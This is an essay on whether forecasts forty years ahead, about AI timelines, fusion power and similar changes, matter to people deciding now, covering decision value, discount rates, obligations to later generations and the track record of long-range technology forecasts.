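# Forecasts forty years ahead and whether they matter to people deciding now

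## The objection and its three premises

A long-range forecast is an estimate of what the world will be like decades from now. Governments rely on such forecasts when they set pension ages or plan power supply, and people have made them about artificial intelligence since the first computers of the 1940s. A common objection is that a change forty years away will come after nearly everyone now working has retired, so knowing about it gives no one deciding today a reason to decide differently. The objection has no fixed name, so we will call it the *horizon objection*.

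Suppose a forecaster says that fusion power stations, which would make electricity from the reaction that heats the sun, will probably be supplying the grid in forty years. An energy minister deciding whether to license a gas-fired station asks what he should do differently this year. The manager of a materials laboratory asks how anyone could know such a thing, when researchers have been trying to make fusion practical since the 1950s. A 25-year-old engineer, who will be 65 by then, asks what it has to do with her. All three are inclined to dismiss the forecast, but for different reasons, some better than others.

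### Horizons and dates

The *forecast horizon* is the time between the making of a forecast and the date it is about, forty years in the fusion case. Eurostat's *Glossary:Forecast horizon* (2021) has much the same definition, and there anything beyond two years already counts as long-term, so a forty-year forecast is a long way outside ordinary statistical practice. (Technical users start the clock at the last period for which they have data, as in forvis' *Glossary*. Over forty years the difference hardly matters.)

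A *planning horizon* is how far ahead a plan runs. The minister's budget may run for four years and the power station he is licensing may run for thirty or more, while foresters plan a century ahead. A long-range forecast can still be useful to someone with a short plan, for instance when the plan includes building something that will stand for sixty years.

Neither of these is the date when forecasts stop being accurate. A weather service that published a forecast for this day next year would have a forecast horizon of a year, but its forecasts beyond the first couple of weeks would be little better than the seasonal average.

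Operations researchers, who study problems such as scheduling and stock-keeping, use "forecast horizon" differently, to mean the date beyond which further information about the future would not change the best decision now. The bibliography *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* includes work on rules for finding such dates. *Decision-relevant horizon* is a less confusing name for this, since a forecast can have a horizon of forty years when the person hearing it has a decision-relevant horizon of three.

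The objection also includes the word "probably". A probability forecast attaches a number to an event and a date, such as a 30% chance of commercial fusion by 2046. The *median arrival date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He puts half of his probability before that date and half after it, including the chance that it never happens, so he is not predicting that it will happen in 2045.

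At the start of 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of technology predictions that uses bounds instead of medians. Each item has a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date, or the label "not in my lifetime". A "no earlier than" date is a much stronger claim than a median because it allows almost no chance that the technology will arrive sooner.

AI forecasters often put dates on different events, whereas people will at least agree on whether fusion has arrived. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on society, which would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. For a sense of scale, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 909 years in farming society and doubles every 6.3 years in industrial society. *Human-level AI* is defined by ability, and for Bostrom it means machines with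 common sense that can learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. *Superintelligence* is ability far beyond that of humans. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 when he wrote of a machine that surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

These milestones could arrive at different times. A system might be transformative without being human-level if it were superb at industrial research but hopeless at everything else. A human-level system might also change very little if it cost a fortune to run. Bostrom expects superhuman machines to follow human-level ones quickly, but a forecaster who disagrees could put decades between them.

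### Why forty years

Forty years is the length of a working lifetime from 25 to 65, though that span is a convention more than a fact. The World Economic Forum's *We're moving fast. But nobody knows where we're going* (2017) notes that a few decades ago people could count on retiring at about 60 to 65 and no longer can. If people work to 70, a working lifetime becomes forty-five years.

There is a reason to choose forty years, though, because it is the shortest horizon by which everyone now at work will have retired. If today's workers are spread evenly between 25 and 65 and all retire at 65, half of them will still be working in twenty years, a quarter in thirty and none in forty. An objection that set the limit at twenty years would therefore not apply to half of today's workers.

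But a median forecast of forty years gives the event an even chance of happening sooner. The table shows the shrinking workforce alongside the chance that the event has already happened, assuming the forecaster gives it the same chance every year until it happens. For a median of forty years, the yearly chance is about 1.7%.

| Years from now | Share of today's workers still working | Chance that the event has happened |
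| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 75% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 30 | 25% | 41% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% |

On these numbers, an average member of today's workforce has about a 28% chance of seeing the event before retirement. Assuming a constant yearly chance overstates the probability in the early years, because a technology that still needs several inventions in a row is less likely to arrive in the first decade than in the fourth. Still, the engineer in the example is wrong to infer from a median of forty years that the event will happen after retirement.

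Some writers suspect that forecasters' own careers and lifespans influence the dates they predict. Bostrom calls two decades "a sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to get attention, far enough off for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible, and close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Brooks stopped his list at 2050 because he would be 95 by then and, he suspected, too tired to argue about the results. Kevin Kelly, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, goes further and proposes as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the predictor's own lifetime.

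The evidence for Kelly's law is thin. It began with a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who kept no data. In Kelly's own collection of predictions about the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI arrives, only half fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming everyone lives to 100. If the law held, older people should expect AI markedly sooner than younger people do. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, effectively zero, between age and predicted time to AI in one data set of predictions. So the working lifetime explains why listeners stop listening at forty years, but it is much less clear that it explains the dates forecasters give.

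### The argument in numbered form

The forty-year objection has no canonical statement, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any one person, but several people have said similar things. In 1972 a group of machine-intelligence researchers said it was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their work on society, which *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* treats as disingenuous. Much later the computer scientist Oren Etzioni placed superintelligence beyond the "foreseeable horizon". Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls the debate from before ChatGPT. One side said that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years and that preparation could take just as long, so work should start at once. The other side, in her paraphrase, answered "No it won't, so that would be a waste of time". Toner thinks both positions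 made sense.

"A waste of time" could mean several things, and a reconstruction has to separate them:

1. **Concern premise.** People now working have no reason to care about changes that come after they retire.
2. **Skill premise.** Forecasts forty years ahead are no better than a simple baseline guess.
3. **Action premise.** No decision made today would differ if a forty-year forecast were different.
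4. **Conclusion.** A forecast about a date more than a working lifetime away is uninformative for people making decisions now.

"Uninformative" means something different in each premise. The engineer means that the forecast, though possibly right, matters only to other people. The laboratory manager means that it is unreliable. He might care a great deal about fusion in forty years if he thought anyone could predict it. The minister means that it is unusable. He may care about the forecast and believe it, but still have no current decision that it should change.

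People who don't separate the three premises can defend the objection indefinitely by switching between them. When shown that a forecasting method has a good record, they answer that nobody alive will be in post to benefit. When someone mentions their grandchildren, they answer that nobody can predict that far ahead anyway. Each reply may be worth considering, but it is a new argument and needs its own evidence.

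### Which premises are enough on their own

Decision theory has a measure for what a forecast is worth to someone with a choice to make. Write *a* for an act, U(*a*) for how well it turns out and *f* for the forecast one hears. The value of hearing it is

V = E[ max over *a* of E(U(*a*) | *f*) ] − max over *a* of E(U(*a*)).

V is how much better one expects to do by choosing after hearing the forecaster than by choosing without the forecast. It is zero exactly when the same act would be best whatever the forecaster said.

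The action premise amounts to the claim that V is zero for every decision anyone now faces. If true, it is enough by itself to establish the conclusion, however accurate the forecasts are. Astronomers can time a solar eclipse forty years ahead to within minutes, for example, but the minister will sign the same licence regardless. However, the premise nearly restates the conclusion, and because it covers every decision, a single counterexample would refute it. Defenders of early action often offer the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years.

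The action premise does not favour doing nothing either. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to AI forecasts "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention". Her intervention is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models, and she wants people to work for it now, whichever forecaster is right. If she is right about the pause, V is zero but people still have a great deal to do. Even when the horizon objection succeeds, it concerns only the worth of a forecast and does not establish that the distant event can safely be ignored.

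The skill premise is also enough by itself, but only in a strict form. *Forecast skill* is accuracy relative to a baseline, such as the historical frequency of similar events. A common score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's error, so a perfect forecaster scores 1 and one who only matches the baseline scores 0. The strict form of the premise is that forty-year forecasters add nothing to the baseline. If that is true, someone who already knows the baseline learns nothing from them.

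A rough forecast can still change a decision. Suppose that keeping a coastal site free for a fusion plant costs the minister £10 million, and that lacking the site would cost £200 million in today's money if fusion arrives by the forecast date. Keeping it free is worthwhile if the probability of fusion by then is above 5%. The minister had assumed 1%, so he had no reason to keep it. A forecaster with some record of success then tells him only that the probability is somewhere between 20% and 80%. That changes his decision, and another ten years spent narrowing the range would not change it again, because the whole range is above 5%.

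A forecaster who scores zero may also provide useful information. If events always take twice as long to arrive as she says, she may score worse than the baseline, but anyone who knows this can double her figures and do very well. Brooks gives a real example of this kind of error. In 2011 SpaceX expected its Falcon Heavy rocket to fly in 2013, and at the start of 2018 it had still not flown. His rule is that things always take longer than you think. But such corrections can fail. Brooks says that by his own rules of thumb, IPv6, the newer addressing system for the internet, should have been universal by about 2010. At the end of 2017 it carried between under 2% and just over 20% of traffic, depending on the category. So the skill premise has to mean that forecasts are useless even after correction for known biases, and most people who say "nobody can predict that far" have not checked that.

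People who raise this objection have a reason for it. Bostrom observes that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. A technology forty years away may not have a prototype yet. Brooks doubts that many people would believe any date for practical fusion power.

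The concern premise is the weakest of the three on its own. Suppose someone who cares only about her own career owns a toll bridge that she plans to sell in ten years. The price she gets will depend on the traffic buyers expect over the following decades, so a forecast for year forty is relevant to her income in year ten, and perhaps to whether she repaints the bridge this summer. The concern premise therefore supports the conclusion only if the distant change has no earlier effects, through prices or through what other people do in expectation of it, and if the decision-maker is acting for herself. The engineer choosing a speciality may be acting for himself, but the minister is signing on behalf of a country that includes young children.

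## Who has reason to care about changes after they retire

A person can defend the concern premise without being selfish. A hospital manager, for example, has a budget for this year's patients and would exceed her authority by spending part of it on a problem forty years away. Most jobs have similar limits, and they are useful. The hospital's board, for instance, can judge her on this year's waiting times but not on anything that will happen in 2066.

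People who are not yet born cannot vote elected officials out. An energy minister who raises electricity bills now to pay for cheaper power in 2066 is charging voters for something that many of them will never use. The people who do use it will probably be richer than the voters who paid. If income per head grows by 2% a year, it will be 2.2 times as high in forty years. People in 2066 will also know far more about fusion than the minister does, and may find a cheaper way to get what he was trying to buy for them. He has only a few working hours a week for anything that isn't urgent, and he could spend them on a forecast about next winter instead of one about 2066.

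These are good reasons for most people to spend most of their working day on something else, but the concern premise is the much stronger claim that they have no reason to care at all. Scarce attention is a reason to set priorities, but the minister could still ask a civil servant to spend an afternoon on the forecast. The limits on the hospital manager's job make sense only if somebody else is responsible for the longer term. The point about voters depends on who will be alive in forty years and what they will need. The likely wealth of later people is a more serious consideration, and economists have a way to quantify it.

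### Who will be working and who will be alive

With workers spread evenly over ages 25 to 65, as in the earlier table, the share still at work after *t* years is (40 − *t*)/40, which reaches zero at forty years if everyone stops at 65. But the economist Robert Shiller, writing for Project Syndicate, says that his students are preparing for working lives of fifty years or more. He says that practically all of them try to be futurists when they choose which skills to learn, because they know that changing career in mid-life is hard. With fifty-year careers, the share of workers still at work after forty years is (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, and a student who starts at 22 has ten years left. These students clearly have a reason to care about changes that far ahead, even though there may be no good fifty-year forecast and they can protect themselves to some extent by learning skills that many occupations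 use.

The formula also leaves out everybody who has not started work yet. Estimating how many people alive today will still be alive in forty years requires the world's population at each age and the chance of surviving another forty years from that age. The table uses round numbers close to United Nations population estimates and current life tables.

| Age now | Share of world population | Chance of living forty more years | Age in forty years | Survivors as a share of everyone now alive |
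| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 41% | 91% | 40 to 64 | 37% |
| 25 to 44 | 29% | 66% | 65 to 84 | 19% |
| 45 and over | 30% | 8% | 85 and over | 2% |

That is about 58%, or some 4.8 billion people. Nearly two-thirds of them will be between 40 and 64, when people tend to run companies and ministries. So once all of today's workers have retired, today's children and students will be the senior half of the workforce.

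At roughly British death rates, about 45% of today's workers will still be alive in forty years, when none of them will be working. This assumes that workers are spread evenly by age. About 87% of 25-year-olds reach 65, three-quarters of 35-year-olds reach 75, half of 45-year-olds reach 85 and a tenth of 55-year-olds reach 95.

Economic changes still affect people after they retire, because pensioners live on what other people produce, whether the money reaches them through taxes, dividends or their children. If the 25-year-old engineer pays into a pension this year, she will start drawing on that money at 65, so what she gets back depends on the economy of the 2060s and after. If fusion power arrives in the month she retires, it won't affect her salary, but it will change her heating bill and the value of any shares she holds in gas companies. If she has a child at 30, that child will be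 35 and in the middle of a career when she retires.

### Jobs with a longer horizon

In a few fields, people have to deal now with problems forty years away, though the hospital manager argued that such problems are somebody else's job. A British forester who plants Sitka spruce this year expects someone to fell it in about forty years, so she needs a species that will suit the climate of the 2060s. Oak takes a century or more.

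Pension officials plan over similar periods. The trustees of Social Security, the US federal pension scheme, publish a 75-year projection of its finances every year. In 2007 the British Parliament passed a law raising the state pension age to 68 between 2044 and 2046, nearly forty years ahead. Later Parliaments can change the date, but a worker in her twenties in 2007 could start to plan around it. Most of the ministers responsible would be long retired by the time it took effect.

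Nuclear waste has the longest horizons. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency set radiation limits covering a million years for a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Ordinary public accounts also have to include distant costs. HM Treasury's *2026 Discount rates HMT* (2025) gives British public bodies one rate for valuing liabilities due within five years, and separate rates for medium-term, long-term and "very long term" ones. A body that must clean up a site decades from now therefore includes the estimated cost in this year's accounts.

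Private investors also price payments due in forty years. In June 2026, the Bank of England's curve of inflation-adjusted bond yields extended to forty years, where the yield was 2.0%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review of the rate the British government uses to compare present and future benefits, gives this figure. Some buyers of these bonds are pension funds that will owe money to pensioners in the 2060s. Others plan to sell within a year and are in the same position as the owner of the toll bridge.

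In all these cases a tree, a contract or a radioactive isotope sets the dates. No liability falls due when fusion arrives, so thinking about it may not be part of any official's job. Parliaments and employers can give people a reason to care about the years after they retire, but they often haven't.

### How much less year forty counts

A defender of the concern premise can retreat to a weaker claim, that people have less reason to care about year forty than about next year. Economists express this as a *discount rate*. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit *t* years away has a weight of

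1/(1 + *r*)^*t*

relative to the same benefit today. Small differences in the rate make large differences over forty years.

| Yearly rate | Who has used it | Weight at forty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | The Stern Review of climate economics, 2006 | 0.57 |
| 2% | US regulators, under guidance of 2023 that the government has since withdrawn | 0.45 |
| 3% | The UK's new headline rate, and the lower of two current US rates | 0.31 |
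| 3.5% | The UK's headline rate until 2026 | 0.25 |
| 7% | The higher of two current US rates | 0.07 |

Britain's social discount rate had been 3.5% since 2003, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. Ministers cut it to 3% in autumn 2026 after Freeman and Groom's review. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

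The British government uses lower discount rates for distant years. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which predates the cut in the headline rate, the rate fell from 3.5% to 3% after year thirty, so a pound in year forty counted for 27p. With the new headline rate of 3%, it counts for 31p if the rate stays the same after year thirty, or 32p if it falls to the 2.5% that Freeman and Groom recommended for those years.

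The reason to use a discount rate that falls over time is that the right rate is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The weight at forty years is then either 0.67 or 0.14, which averages 0.41, the same as a constant rate of about 2.3% would give. That is below the 3% midpoint because the low-rate case contributes most of the average. Over a century the equivalent rate falls to about 1.7%. Freeman and Groom call the theoretical case for falling rates robust, but using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, they arrived at a gentler fall than the Treasury had been using.

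The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, lowered its discount rate to 2% in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which uses 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption. A harm of $1 billion in year forty counts for $67 million today at 7% and $307 million at 3%, compared with $453 million at 2%.

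People disagree about which version experts supported. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from the advocacy group EDGI, claims that 2% has wide support among economists and philosophers. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) found that most of the nine people the government had asked to review the draft thought fundamental parts of the discount-rate changes were ill-advised.

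Year forty still counts at all of these rates. Even at 7%, a regulator would presumably want to know about a $67 million loss. One of Shiller's students could do the same calculation for her own career. With level pay for fifty years and a rate of 3.5%, her last ten years account for about 9% of the present value of her pay, slightly more than her first two years do.

### Growth, risk and impatience

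A discount rate is a sum of several things, and most of it has nothing to do with how much later people matter. The standard breakdown is the *Ramsey formula*, after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In the version that HM Treasury used to reach 3.5%, it reads

*r* = δ + *L* + μ*g*.

The last term covers growth: *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per head, which the Treasury put at 2%, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With μ = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra pound. *L* is an allowance for catastrophes that would upset any plan, at 1% a year. δ is *pure time preference*, or impatience, the rate at which a benefit counts for less merely because it comes later. The Treasury put it at 0.5%.

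Over forty years, growth alone reduces the weight of a pound to 0.45, catastrophic risk alone to 0.67, and impatience alone to 0.82. Together they reduce it to 0.25. So a civil servant who used the 3.5% rate was mostly assuming that people in 2066 would be richer and that the plan might come to nothing, since only 0.5 percentage points of the rate came from judging that their welfare counted for less.

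The concern premise depends on δ being far higher than the Treasury's 0.5%. δ would have to be about 12% a year for a person's welfare in year forty to count for a hundredth as much as a person's welfare today. The plausible range in the studies behind the Treasury's figure was 0% to 1%. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%, but conceded that some views of welfare require zero and that good evidence about the public's preferences is scarce. The research centre CETEx recommended zero in its submission on the British rate.

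Freeman and Groom also recommended that the official rate make no allowance for individual mortality, which contradicts the concern premise. An individual may reasonably discount a benefit she may not live to enjoy, but after she dies, other people in the country can still enjoy it.

The growth term can't fully support the minister's position either. It relies on a forecast that later people will be richer, but the distant changes most worth warning about are often those that would make them poorer. Freeman and Groom propose separate discount rates for what they call social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparation, which are useful mainly when the economy is in severe decline. The rate would be 1.5% for thirty years and 1% after that, giving a benefit in year forty a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary road or railway. For "transformational" projects, which may change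 the growth rate of the whole economy, they think no standard schedule is suitable and recommend a full analysis of who gains and who loses.

### Whether impatience is defensible

Ramsey himself wanted δ to be zero. In "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928) he wrote that discounting later enjoyments compared with earlier ones is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". A toothache in 2066 will hurt as much as a toothache today, and it seems smaller only because it is hard to picture. (He wasn't always so strict. In a talk to a Cambridge discussion society three years earlier, he had cheerfully remarked that the eventual death of everything has almost no present value at compound discount.)

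Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing time with space. Nobody thinks that an injury matters less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it. Distance often accompanies things that do matter, such as uncertainty about whether the injury will happen, but then one should count the uncertainty itself. Parfit thought the same was true of time. If later benefits are less certain, or will go to richer people, an analyst can adjust for each of those facts where it applies. A single discount rate that stands in for all of them will be wrong whenever some apply and others don't. He pointed out that at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in five hundred years, though a small rate applied over forty years doesn't produce such an absurd result.

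Impatience is a weak reason for people to care less about changes after they retire. Matthew Taylor, a health economist at the York Health Economics Consortium, observes that people generally prefer good experiences sooner, as children do when they count the days to a birthday. But that preference is about timing within one's own life, so it doesn't show how much weight to give other people's experiences. It isn't even consistent within one life, since his colleague Hayden Holmes thinks that many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health later.

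The best reply is that with δ at zero, the present generation owes its successors an outrageous amount. Take a simple economy in which capital earns a constant return *i* and people save a share *s* of their income. The plan that is best for everyone over time has consumption growing at (*i* − δ)/μ a year. Capital grows at *si*. For the two to keep pace,

*s* = (*i* − δ)/(μ*i*).

If δ is zero, people should save a share of their income equal to 1/μ. With Freeman and Groom's value of 1.25 for μ, they should save 80% for later, richer people. Ramsey noticed that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow used such results to argue for a positive δ, and held that morality allows people to give extra weight to themselves and those close to them.

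Parfit accepted that there is a limit to what one generation must give up for another, but he thought people should describe it as a limit on the sacrifice anyone can demand of us, not as a reason to value later people less. He also accepted that parents may favour their own children, but did not think this allowed anyone to do grave harm to strangers, now or in the future. Parfit seems clearly right about harms. Arrow's argument about saving also has force, although models with technical progress require less saving than the one it uses.

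Even if Arrow is right, his argument gives the concern premise very little support. Suppose capital earns 3% and we raise δ, the discount rate on future welfare, until the model's optimal saving rate is an ordinary 20%. δ is then 2.25% a year, several times the rate the Treasury uses, but the welfare of people forty years from now still gets 41% of the weight of our own.

### Scheffler on work that others will finish

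The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people have a reason besides generosity to care about those who live after them, because their enthusiasm for their own lives depends on it. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be appalled and would lose their enthusiasm for much of what they now do. A cancer researcher whose work may take decades to produce a treatment would see little point in continuing. Scheffler suspects that people would also lose enthusiasm for activities with no obvious future benefit, perhaps even reading history or writing songs.

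Scheffler uses a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, to separate this reaction from grief for children and friends who would die in the collision. In the novel, humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one will be born to replace the people now alive. He expects people to despair in this case too, which would mean they had been relying all along on strangers not yet born. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of those strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

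Fusion research fits his account well. Those who began it in the 1950s have retired or died without seeing a fusion power station, and their work makes sense largely because others have continued it. An engineer who joins the field now can't consistently say that nothing after her retirement concerns her, since her own work may not succeed until then.

Scheffler offers no data on how people would react, and two of the philosophers who comment in the same book doubt his predictions. Harry Frankfurt replies that people value music, friendship and solving hard problems for their own sake, and could continue to do so even if they knew the asteroid was coming. Susan Wolf points out that humanity will die out eventually. If we can live with that, it is unclear why an earlier date should make a day's work pointless. Scheffler answers that people need humanity to last for a long time, though not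 for ever. This is plausible, but he leaves the length vague.

His argument also applies to fewer changes than it first seems to, because in both of his cases nobody is left to take over. If people in 2066 get their electricity from fusion instead of gas, as a forecast might predict, the engineer will still have successors to continue her projects. Those projects give her a strong reason to care whether anyone will be around in forty years, but a much weaker reason to care how people will get their electricity.

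## How accurate forecasts over decades have been

The laboratory manager's doubt that anyone can predict fusion forty years ahead is hard to test against past forecasts. Forecasters made many predictions for 1980, 2000 and 2020, but few are precise enough to score, and hardly any were made as much as forty years in advance.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *f*, her score is

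(*f* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who says 50% about everything scores 0.25 every time. Over many forecasts one takes the average. A forecaster can expect her best score by stating the probability she really believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

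A low score may only mean the questions were easy, so readers also need a simple baseline's score for comparison. Suppose ten countries might build nuclear weapons and exactly one will test a weapon in the next 25 years. Four people forecast each country's chance of testing one.

| Forecaster | Country that tests | Another suspect | Each of the other eight | Average Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
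| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 |
| No change | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.100 | −0.11 |
| Cautious specialist | 60% | 60% | 5% | 0.054 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident specialist | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.164 | −0.82 |

Skill is again one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. The cautious specialist can't tell which of the two suspects will go ahead, but she has a skill of 0.40 because she knows that the other eight probably won't. The overconfident specialist knows that too, but does much worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

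Whether a forecast shows skill can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion. The forecast was far better than assuming no change from 1980, which would have given 4.4 billion. But continuing the growth rate of the time, about 1.8% a year, would have given 6.3 billion, which is slightly closer, so the forecast was accurate but showed no skill against that baseline.

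### The skill horizon in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have studied how skill declines as forecasts reach further ahead more thoroughly than anyone else, since they make new forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. They compare their forecasts with *climatology*, the historical record for the place and season. The *forecast skill horizon* is the point beyond which a forecast is no better than climatology. For a long time, meteorologists thought it was about two weeks, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless (the butterfly effect).

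ECMWF, the European weather centre, has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004. It finds skill beyond two weeks if forecasters choose carefully what they try to predict. Forecasts now have skill up to roughly 16 to 23 days ahead for conditions at one place and moment, and a good deal further ahead for averages over longer periods and larger areas. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Janousek, 2014) illustrates the range with the wind speed at one spot at one instant, a region's average temperature over a week, and rainfall across a continent over a month. A single gust depends on details that nobody can measure, while a continent's monthly rainfall depends partly on things that change slowly, such as ocean temperatures.

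Averaging doesn't always help, though. Li and Stechmann (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of the Effects of Space Averaging and Time Averaging*, compared forecasts up to nine days ahead with what happened, using averages over different periods and areas. At Madison, Wisconsin, averaging over two days improved temperature forecasts about as much as averaging over a circle 900 km across. For rain, the larger area helped much more than the longer period. Worldwide, averaging over time helped less than Li and Stechmann had expected. Weekly averages aren't necessarily much easier to predict than daily values, even though they vary more smoothly.

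Even weather forecasting has no single number of days beyond which it fails, so there is no reason to expect a single number of years for forecasts of population, borders and fusion. Demographers can look a long way ahead because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. The arrival of fusion is a single event that depends on many others, so it is harder to forecast far ahead, as a gust of wind is harder to forecast than a wet month.

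A sensible forecaster also falls back on historical averages when looking too far ahead to do better. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, describe a weather model from the company Salient that they tested from 1 to 126 days ahead. At long range its forecasts approach climatology, the historical pattern for the time of year, and they count this as one of its merits. Such a forecast has a skill of about zero, so people learn nothing new from it but aren't misled either. People who predict inventions have rarely been this cautious about the distant future.

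### Lists of predicted inventions

The best-known list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts independently rate each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". He counted an item as correct if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% passed. The best-rated items included the use of computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

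Kahn and Wiener had written that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may not have expected that share of the list to come true, and elsewhere they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But Muehlhauser points to the book's second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they must have given each of the hundred items on the main list a probability above 83%. If they gave every item 92%, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

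A reader who knew about the forecasters' overconfidence could have halved every probability and scored about 0.25. This corrects the overconfidence but adds no skill, because every item still has the same probability. Any information in the forecast came from the choice of the hundred items. Measuring it would require knowing how many items would have come true on a list made by ordinary engineers in 1967, but nobody asked them for one.

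*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a similar exercise at the US Army Research Laboratory and gives the results of several earlier studies. These include Albright's, one by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) on forecasts about mental health care, and one by Fye and colleagues (2013) on technology forecasts with a stated year of arrival.

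| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | A good enough average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | The scenario happened or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| 81 military technologies | 20 to 29 | A proven system, a product on sale or trial use, anywhere in the world | 76%, with part marks |
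| Technologies in Fye and colleagues' study | 1 to 10 | Arrival near the stated year | 38% to 39% |
| The same study | 11 or more | Arrival near the stated year | 14% |

The range from 14% to 76% comes largely from differences in how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if its error was within 30% of the forecast's length, so a technology due in twenty years could arrive up to six years early or late, and one due in five years up to eighteen months. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. If a gun-sight due in 2020 had gone on sale in 2005, they would have counted the forecast as a success, and Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. People seem to be much better at predicting what will exist by a given date than when it will arrive. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as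 outliers, so even their 14% doesn't apply to forecasts forty years ahead.

The military study's methods also favoured the forecasts in other ways. Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. They discarded statements that were too vague to judge and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest. The ten judges were all senior US Army scientists, and they assessed the forecasts two years before they were due. Kott and Perconti also didn't count important technologies that none of the five writers had foreseen, which they admit is a serious limitation. A general who had relied on these writers would have been well prepared for most of the weapons on the list but might have been surprised by weapons that weren't on it.

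A second figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. This measure is much too generous, because a 1950s forecast of working fusion power by 2000 would count as correct.

The mental health forecasts are easier to compare with chance. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine of the 18 scenarios would happen and nine would not, and it was right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least as well about one time in twenty. But doing better than a coin toss is a low standard if most proposed health care reforms are never carried out.

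In two independent sets, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than other forecasts. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computers and communications were correct, against less than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's set, the average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and armour. A fusion power station would fall in the second group. Albright suggests that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue.

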